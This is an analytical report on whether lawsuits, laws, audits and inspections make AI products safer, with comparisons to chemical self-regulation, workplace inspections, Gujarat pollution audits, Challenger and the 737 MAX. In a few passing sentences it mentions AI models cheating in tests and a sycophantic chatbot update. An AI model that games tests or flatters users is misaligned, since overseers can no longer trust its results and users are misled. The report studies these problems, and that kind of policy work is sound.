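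### Lawsuits, hearings and launches

| Date | Pressure on the companies | What the companies did |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI and Altman | OpenAI announced a series of changes to ChatGPT |
| Early September | California's attorney general opened an investigation into OpenAI | On 2 September OpenAI promised parental controls within a month |
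| 11 September | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children | |
| 16 September | Raine's father testified to a Senate panel | OpenAI announced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers and a plan for age prediction |
| 18 September | Senator Josh Hawley demanded documents from Altman | On 29 September OpenAI launched parental controls |
| October | California adopted SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, and two senators announced a bill on minors' use of them | On 29 October Character.AI announced its ban, to take effect by 25 November |
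| January 2026 | OpenAI faced seven lawsuits from 2025 alleging psychological harm | On 20 January OpenAI began to introduce age prediction |

The closest match in timing between outside pressure and a safety announcement is on 16 September. Bloomberg Government's *Parents Slam OpenAI, Character.AI Over Safety in Senate Hearing* (2025) reports that Raine's father accused OpenAI of putting speed and market share ahead of young people's safety. OpenAI had announced its teen version that morning, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI announces special ChatGPT for teenagers ahead of Senate hearing*. Companies choose when to make announcements, so the hearing probably influenced the date. Its influence on the product is much less clear, since OpenAI took another four months to release age prediction.

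It is also hard to tell whether the lawsuit led to the parental controls. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Launches Parental Controls for ChatGPT After Teen’s Death* (2025) notes that OpenAI announced them after the Raine family sued. But OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) says the company had begun building such features "earlier this year". If so, the lawsuit may have brought the launch forward without causing it. OpenAI has an interest in appearing to have acted voluntarily, and only dated internal plans could settle the question. Regulators had some say in the details, because OpenAI consulted the attorneys general of California and Delaware, according to its *Introducing parental controls* (2025).

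Age prediction also has a commercial explanation. Profit's *OpenAI introduces global age prediction feature on ChatGPT to identify minor accounts* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched the feature while preparing to allow adult content, a plan that depended on recognising children.

Publicity could also have led to both the legal pressure and the new features. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) points to several high-profile tragedies that drew attention to the risks for minors. Executives would have seen this news too, and might have added the features even if senators had not acted.

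Character.AI's ban on teenagers talking to its chatbots is the clearest evidence that regulators can prompt a substantial safety change, because the company named them among its reasons. In a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), it said that regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". The company was unusual in acknowledging that users can be at risk even when filters work. The ban was also commercially costly, since about 10% of the company's 20 million users were minors. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, reports that the company faced several lawsuits at the time, so it is uncertain how much regulators influenced the decision. A lawyer for some of the families called the ban a "good first step" but said that Character.AI had not explained how it would verify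 ages.

The FTC's (2025) September orders included useful questions about how companies test for harm before and after a launch and how they make money from users' engagement. A company that had never measured whether its safeguards worked would have had to admit this to a federal agency or avoid the question. The FTC could not have punished anyone through these orders alone, because it issued them under a power to conduct studies that have no specific law-enforcement purpose.

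### A British deadline and 128 changes

A rule with a fixed starting date allows a better test. Britain's Age Appropriate Design Code took full effect in September 2021. Under the code, online services that children are likely to use must give children high-privacy settings by default, unless there is a compelling reason not to.

*Impact of regulation on children's digital lives* (Wood, 2024), a study for a research centre at the London School of Economics (LSE), found 128 child-safety and privacy changes that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap had announced since 2017. The companies announced 42 of them in 2021 and the other 86 over more than six years, or about 14 a year.

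The type of change also fits the code. Wood classed 63 of the 128 changes as default protections, which work without any action by the child or a parent. Only 12 of these predate 2021, while 25 came in that year, mostly in summer and early autumn. In July 2021, for example, Instagram began making new accounts private by default for users under 16. Snap was an exception. It made most of its changes in 2023, when the European Union's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act, both broader laws, were coming.

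Only five of the companies' announcements cited a specific law, and none cited the British code, so Wood infers the cause from the timing and content of the changes. He suggests that companies avoid praising regulation because they fear more of it. His inference is stronger than any the chatbot timeline allows, because the companies knew the deadline in advance and, shortly before it, several made the kind of change the law required.

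Wood used to be deputy commissioner at the regulator that wrote the code, and the campaign group 5Rights Foundation is a partner in the research centre. That may have affected how he interpreted the changes, but it cannot explain why so many came in one summer. A bigger limitation is that he counted announcements, so a small menu change counts as much as a redesign. He asked 50 companies for more information, and only eight replied.

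A follow-up study looked at 108 changes on 70 platforms between 2024 and 2026. LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety* (2026) reports that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap had moved from default protections towards tools such as parental controls. These controls work only if a parent switches them on, and LSE's *Social media companies make significant child privacy and safety changes* (2024) had already warned that few families use them.

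In *Regulation is working. That might be the problem*, Posos Devrani (2026) argues that rules push companies towards whatever is easiest to document. She blames a clause in the Online Safety Act under which a company that follows the official codes has met its legal duty. Such a company gains nothing legally by doing more, even if it knows the codes' measures are not enough. Wijen made a similar argument about sustainability standards.

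Age checks are an example. The follow-up found at least one method of checking or estimating age on 46 of the 70 platforms, and many of these platforms cited the Online Safety Act as the reason. But Posos Devrani also cites a survey by the charity Internet Matters in which almost half of children considered age checks easy to bypass. About a third said they had bypassed them, and more than a quarter of parents had let their child do so. A regulator who counted only the platforms with age checks would therefore overestimate how well the checks work.

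Posos Devrani also raises a more innocent explanation for the move towards tools. The four companies had already introduced many default protections by 2024, so tools may have been what was left to build. The smaller and newer platforms in the study still introduced mostly default protections. Companies also need some certainty about what the law requires. If following the code offered no legal protection, they would have less reason to follow it, and a court would have to decide what was enough in each case.

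More active regulators might reduce the problem without a change in the law. 5Rights Foundation's *Ofcom intervention pushes Snap, Meta and Roblox to commit to child safety* reports that Snap promised effective age checks after Ofcom, Britain's online-safety regulator, intervened. Such checks could protect children. All three companies also promised to notify Ofcom when they update their risk assessments, but that alone protects nobody. 5Rights adds that children's exposure to harmful content has remained "stubbornly unchanged".

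### New York City's audits of hiring software

A law can require evidence of results and still produce very little of it. In July 2023 New York City became the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses certain automated tools to screen applicants must pay for an independent audit every year, post a summary online and tell applicants about the tool.

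The audit's main figure is the impact ratio, which divides the share of one group that the tool selects by the share of the most successful group. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give an example with 100 men and 100 women. If 50 men and 40 women advance, the ratio for women is

0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8.

American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio far below that and keep using the tool.

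Few employers published audit results. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, only 14 had posted an audit. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it is weak evidence about employers of, for example, warehouse staff.

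The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies to them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Suppose two companies use identical software. The first weights the score at 50% and the interview and CV at 25% each, so it needs an audit. The second weights the score at 30% and the interview at 40%, so it doesn't. An applicant whom the software treats unfairly is protected only at the first company, and cannot tell which company that is.

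Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit cannot know whether the employer is breaking the law, is exempt or uses no such tool. Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. NYSSCPA (2024), a society of New York accountants, notes that an earlier version of the rules would have covered most automated hiring tools. The law firm Fisher Phillips explains that employers can properly say they are not covered if human managers play the main part in the decision. Giving managers that role could be an improvement if they think carefully, but a manager who approves nearly every recommendation would satisfy the same condition.

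Employers also have a reason to hide bad audits. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help an applicant win a much larger discrimination case. In a related study, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues found that only nine of 386 published ratios were below 0.8, which is consistent with employers hiding bad results.

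Missing data can hide a problem even in a published audit. In an invented example, an audit counts 100 men, of whom 50 advance, and 100 women, of whom 42 advance, so the women's rate is 0.84 times the men's. If another 40 women did not state their sex and 10 of them advanced, then 52 of all 140 women advanced, and the true ratio is 0.74. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often make this kind of difference. They collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, which covered only about 2% of America's 500 largest companies.

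Enforcement was also weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 report by the New York State Comptroller. The city department in charge had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The department relied on complaints to find violations, but when the comptroller's staff phoned the city's hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department had also not used its own enforcement workbook.

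The city's reviews were therefore also a superficial safeguard, although the potential problems have not been proven to be violations. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. But better enforcement would not close the loophole. Wright and colleagues recommend that the law cover any tool that scores applicants, regardless of how the employer says it uses the score, and that all audits be collected in one public place.

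The law did change some behaviour. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City. But the published audits do not show whether hiring has become fairer.

### When a promise becomes a duty

Frontier safety frameworks began as voluntary policies, and a company that broke its own framework risked little more than embarrassment. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and the state can seek fines from those that don't. The law also protects whistleblowers, who may be the only people able to tell the authorities that a company has skipped a promised test.

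The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes a similar law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million. For the smallest company covered, that is about 0.2% of a year's revenue, so the fine alone may not deter a company that expects to earn more from an early launch. A public finding that the company broke the law might be a stronger deterrent.

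Illinois goes further with the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor with access to internal records could find gaps between policy and practice that outsiders would miss, such as a review queue that nobody staffs.

A legal duty to follow a framework is only as strong as the framework's wording, and OpenAI and xAI had already left important safeguards optional in theirs. The risk of a fine for breaking a promise gives lawyers another reason to prefer such wording. Legislators could counter this by requiring measurable targets.

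Consumer law can also make a promise binding. The FTC and the states can act against companies that deceive their customers, so a company that advertises crisis alerts and knows that they rarely arrive may be breaking the law, even if no law requires it to offer them. A company that never mentioned alerts deceives nobody by not sending them. Consumer law is well suited to superficial safety features because a deception case depends on the difference between what a company claims and what its product does.

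In summer 2026 the FTC began to investigate AI safety at Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly sought documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). By late October it was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios. These demands are more serious than the orders of September 2025, which went to OpenAI but not to Anthropic, because the FTC is now looking for possible violations. Internal documents could show whether staff had tested a safeguard and what they told managers about the results. The investigation has not established that either company deceived anyone.

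Legal pressure can also make companies less open. VandeHei and Allen (2026) point out in *Behind the Curtain* that liability often depends on whether a company could foresee a harm, so an honest warning today may become evidence against it later. They expect company lawyers to tone down such warnings. The same incentive could discourage a company from measuring how often its alerts fail. VandeHei and Allen also give the opposite argument, that a company might defend itself by showing it had warned people and tried to protect them. Laws that require companies to publish frameworks and report incidents limit the loss of openness, because companies can no longer safely stay silent.

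The federal government has so far preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, after the deadline for hiring auditors. The accord provides for outside checks, unlike the White House commitments of 2023. But an auditor whom the company selects and pays, and who works without a finished standard, could easily end up confirming only that the right documents exist.

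### Which harms get attention

The American government has acted quickly when it saw a security threat. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary arrangement that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict foreign access to sensitive technology, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A 2026 Lawfare article calls the result a de facto licensing system.

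These interventions concerned hacking and other security risks. No federal agency held back a chatbot in 2026 because it responded badly to suicidal teenagers. Apart from the FTC's investigation, the response to such harms came mainly from states and courts, which usually act after someone has been hurt. Anthropic's models were back on the market within 19 days of the Commerce Department's order. New Mexico waited from 2023 until August 2026 for its order on Meta's chatbots, and that order protects only users in the state.

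Courts are slow partly because they hear both sides and examine evidence, which makes their decisions fairer and easier to defend. A settlement, such as the one Meta reached with a group of states in August 2026, is faster but reveals less. Settlements can require a company to change its product, but if they require only a payment, the company may treat it as a routine expense.

The different treatment of these risks is partly justified. A model that helps criminals break into hospitals could harm many people before a court heard the first case, while a judge can order a company to fix a chatbot and compensate a family. But compensation is a poor substitute for a working crisis alert. The different treatment may also affect where companies put their effort. Executives who expect the government to block a model over its hacking ability, but expect a lawsuit years later over its effect on a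 teenager, have a stronger reason to finish the hacking tests before launch. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 fits this pattern, though the Hugging Face break-in may explain it just as well.

In Britain, some standalone chatbots may fall outside the Online Safety Act because they are neither search engines nor services on which users share content with one another, according to an analysis by Lorna Woods that Posos Devrani cites. Wood's follow-up study concludes that it is unclear what drove recent safety changes at AI companies, and that American lawsuits and state laws may have contributed. It recommends extending the act to cover chatbots explicitly and requiring child-safety tests before high-risk services launch. Before families began to rely on an alert, a company would then have to show that it reaches parents.

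## What do other industries show about inspections, audits and self-regulation?

Most rules for AI products are too new for anyone to have measured whether they prevent harm. Other industries have had voluntary codes, inspections and paid auditors for decades, and economists have compared firms subject to them with similar firms that were not.

### A voluntary code in the chemical industry

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the industry's American trade association created Responsible Care, a code of more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt. The code required programmes and specialist staff but set no emissions levels. Companies assessed their own progress under what a board member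 called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist" approach. The association never expelled a company for falling short.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies. They used the toxic emissions that 3,606 facilities reported to the American government between 1987 and 1996, and weighted 246 chemicals by how poisonous they are. They then predicted each facility's emissions from its size and type of production:

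relative emissions = actual emissions − predicted emissions.

A positive figure meant that a facility polluted more than others like it.

Companies with higher relative emissions were more likely to join. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies. The study therefore provides no evidence that membership helped, though it also doesn't show that membership made companies worse. In a separate comparison with the years before the code, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by about 2.

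Companies chose whether to join, and members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier. The study also did not measure accidents, which the code was also meant to reduce. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, and King and Lenox suggest that the code may have helped by drawing attention to companies that had not joined.

King and Lenox attribute the members' results to opportunism. If outsiders cannot tell careful members from careless ones, a careless company can join for the reputation and skip the work. The American nuclear industry also regulated itself through an industry body, apparently with more success, but a government regulator backed that body and once ordered a shutdown after the body shared its concerns. King and Lenox suggest that a voluntary code may need "informed outsiders" who can both judge performance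 and impose penalties.

Responsible Care later changed. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry replied that it had replaced the old codes and added a security programme with outside verification. King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that a federal report credited the study with a direct role in improving Responsible Care.

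### Random inspections of workplaces

Safety inspectors often visit a workplace because someone has been hurt or has complained. Inspected workplaces therefore tend to have more injuries than others, which makes inspections look useless. Injuries also usually fall after an unusually bad year, which can make inspections look effective when they did nothing.

California's workplace-safety agency chose some firms in dangerous industries for inspection at random, which let researchers avoid both problems. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms that the agency had not inspected. They counted workers' compensation claims rather than injuries in employers' logs, because inspectors often order firms to keep better records, and recorded injuries then rise.

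Inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs. Levine (2012) told a congressional subcommittee that the reduction seemed to last at least five years. The researchers found no effect on employment, payroll or sales. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms and 5.6% of the others had disappeared, a difference that chance could explain.

The comparison was not a true randomised trial. In a review of the study, the U.S. Department of Labor points out that the researchers did not know which firms had been in the draw, so they had to find similar ones themselves. It rates the evidence that inspections caused the improvement as "moderate".

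The same team later studied a federal programme that chose workplaces by lottery. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, reports that the trial covered 13,251 workplaces and that inspections reduced serious injuries by about 4% over roughly four years, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) reports a larger reduction for the same programme, 9% over five years. The gap may be partly due to the longer period. It may also arise because 24% of the comparison group was inspected within three years anyway, which the 4% estimate does not adjust for. Inspections probably do prevent injuries, but the effect may be smaller than the California study suggested.

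Which sites inspectors visit also matters. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, to double inspections at some plants, assigning the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. When the regulator's inspectors chose where to go, they concentrated on the plants they suspected most. The researchers estimate, using a model, that these visits reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. A regulator inspecting AI products would similarly need enough information to guess which ones are dangerous.

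Levine also warned Congress against judging a voluntary federal safety programme by its members' injury rates. Those rates are far below average, but a below-average rate is a condition of joining. An AI company that volunteers for an outside audit may likewise have been more careful from the start, so its good record would not show that the audit worked.

### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

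Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to pay for a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement at 473 plants over two years. Half the plants, chosen at random, had to use an auditor assigned by the researchers. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees per plant. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy and ranged from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate auditors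 to 52,500 for the most accurate.

The researchers also had engineers repeat measurements at plants under the old system. Auditors at these plants had reported that 7% of readings for particles in chimney smoke were above the legal limit, but the engineers found 59%. Auditors seemed to favour figures just below the limit, which showed compliance without looking suspiciously good.

| System | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Engineers' readings just below the limit |
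|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses and pays the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Assigned auditor, central payment and repeat checks | 39% | 14% |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Across all pollutants, the new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest firms.

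Repeat checks can deter cheating even when most reports escape them. If an auditor falsifies ten readings and each has an independent 20% chance of a repeat check, the chance that engineers check at least one of them is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89, or 89%.

Plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest plants released less into the water. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator's penalties help to explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest audits seem to have changed behaviour mostly at plants that had reason to fear a serious penalty.

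Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they cannot say how much each one contributed, although reported pollution jumped when auditors started being paid for accuracy. If the experiment had run longer, the engineers who repeated the measurements might also have begun to collude with auditors.

Six AI companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors. If each company selects and pays its own, the arrangement will resemble Gujarat's old system. A government could instead assign auditors from an approved list, pay them from a charge on all developers and have a second team repeat some of the tests.

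### From a damaged seal to the Challenger launch

Audits and inspections can reveal a hazard, but an organisation may know about one for years and still carry on. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how this happened before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven.

Rubber seals called O-rings were supposed to keep hot gas inside the space shuttle's booster rockets. Astronomy dates concerns about them to the late 1970s. When gas first damaged a seal, engineers tested it and thought they understood the cause, and the next launch went well. The damage returned a few launches later. Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* explains that a second O-ring held each time, so NASA waived its requirements for the seals instead of stopping flights to redesign the joint. Managers gradually accepted more damage because even the worst case so far had not caused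 a disaster.

Before Challenger's last launch, engineers warned that cold weather made the seals more dangerous. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that they did not have enough data to persuade managers that flying was unsafe. The people who wanted to wait had to prove the danger, although managers could have been required to prove that the seals would work in the cold.

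Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), called this process the normalisation of deviance. She concluded that the launch was a mistake, not misconduct. She explains in *System Effects* that every shuttle mission had faults in many parts, so one more did not look like a warning. AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary from an American health agency, says that knowledge was also scattered among groups that shared little with one another.

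A run of safe flights was weaker evidence than it seemed. If each flight had a 4% chance of disaster (an invented figure), the chance of 20 safe flights in a row would be 0.96²⁰, or 44%, so a very dangerous programme could easily look safe for years. An AI company could be falsely reassured in the same way if its models regularly break the rules in tests without causing damage.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

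Commercial pressure affected the evidence that a regulator relied on in the case of the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing had added an automatic system that could push the aircraft's nose down. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers can learn from past disasters, business pressure led Boeing to suppress many of the safety activities around this system. Boeing argued to regulators that the system's successful use in a military tanker was sufficient evidence of safety, but the 737 MAX version differed in important ways that pilots did not know about. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people, and regulators grounded the fleet for well over a year.

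The American aviation regulator lets employees of a manufacturer do part of the certification work on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft better than a government inspector could. But they also work for a company that wants approval quickly, and the regulator may never see a problem they fail to report. AI regulators would face the same trade-off, because developers employ most of the people who understand their models.

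An AI developer might also make an argument much like Boeing's about the tanker, citing a model's good results in a homework app as evidence that a companion chatbot built on the same model is safe for teenagers. But the chatbot would involve different conversations and different dangers.

### What Kroll and colleagues recommend for AI

Kroll and colleagues argue that safety depends on the whole organisation around a model, and that good components can still combine into a dangerous system. They criticise AI developers for treating tests and documents as if they were enough to make a product safe. A security test has little use if managers routinely release products that fail it. Such testing would be symbolic compliance, because the company would complete the required steps without letting the results affect whether it releases the product.

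Other industries also show the danger of permanent hurry, in which an organisation makes up for delays by cutting safety work. During the Cold War, the US Navy shortened an overhaul of the submarine USS Scorpion to return it to service sooner, and the vessel later sank. Silicon Valley Bank shows how an organisation can suppress bad news. Its risk department found in a test that rising interest rates could badly hurt the bank, then changed the assumptions in its model. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later. An AI company could similarly raise a danger threshold after a model has crossed it.

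Kroll and colleagues favour senior safety roles and staff whose job is to look for ways a product could fail. But they cite experiments in which appointing a devil's advocate had limited effect, because colleagues treated the objections as an exercise. Critics need access to information, protection from retaliation and real influence over decisions. Engineers objected to the Challenger launch, but it went ahead.

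One remedy is to agree in advance which results will delay a launch. Kroll and colleagues describe how large technology companies do this for the reliability of their online services. Suppose a company decides that a service must work 99.9% of the time. In a 30-day month it can then be down for

30 × 24 × 60 × 0.001 = 43 minutes.

If failures use up the 43 minutes, engineers can postpone new features until the service is stable. Leaders can usually override this, but they must then explain the decision in a written review. A chatbot company could adopt a similar rule and postpone new features for teenagers whenever more than, say, 5% of staged crisis conversations failed to produce an alert.

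Kroll and colleagues concede that the method works for reliability partly because breakdowns cost the company money. Where safety conflicts with a company's interests, they think the pressure has to come from outside, for example from regulation. Their evidence also comes mainly from disasters. Other organisations may have been just as rushed and secretive without an accident, so the cases cannot show how much these habits increase the risk. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have rarely tested whether better documentation makes AI systems safer.

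### Would the same methods work for AI?

All of these economic studies relied on harms that someone could count. Some AI safety features are just as easy to check. A tester can stage 100 crises and count the alerts, or upload 100 AI videos and count the labels, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated an auditor's measurements. It is much harder to count the people a flattering chatbot has slowly drawn into a delusion, because many never report it and other causes may have contributed. A regulator that rewarded companies only for countable results could push them to neglect harms that are hard to count.

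Official records can be misleading too. If reported AI incidents rise after New York's reporting law takes effect in January 2027, companies may just be recording more of them, as employers did after safety inspections. King and Lenox could study Responsible Care only because American law already required factories to publish their emissions. They thought such a study would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI companies publish no comparable record of harm.

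AI products also change faster than factories. In Gujarat, the typical repeat check took place ten days after the audit, but OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o and began to withdraw it in less time than that. An auditor repeating a check on an AI product would need access to the exact version that the first team tested, and the company would have to repeat important tests after each major change. Yearly audits could still examine things that change more slowly, such as whether managers act on test results.

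Inspectors may also lack the necessary skills. Gujarat's audit teams had to include qualified engineers and chemists, and they used standard methods to measure pollution. AI testers do not yet agree even on how to measure cheating by a model, and their estimates vary enormously. A second check can reveal a lack of skill or effort, as it did when New York State officials re-examined hiring audits that New York City had already reviewed.

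Finally, the studies needed hundreds of firms, and only a few companies build the most capable models, too few to learn much from a trial comparing strict auditors with lenient ones. But many thousands of organisations use AI products, and researchers could run trials among them. New York City, for example, could assign auditors at random to half of the employers that its hiring law covers, pay those auditors from a common fund and recheck a fifth of their work. The city would first have to stop employers from deciding whether the law applies to them, because those assigned a strict auditor could otherwise declare themselves exempt.
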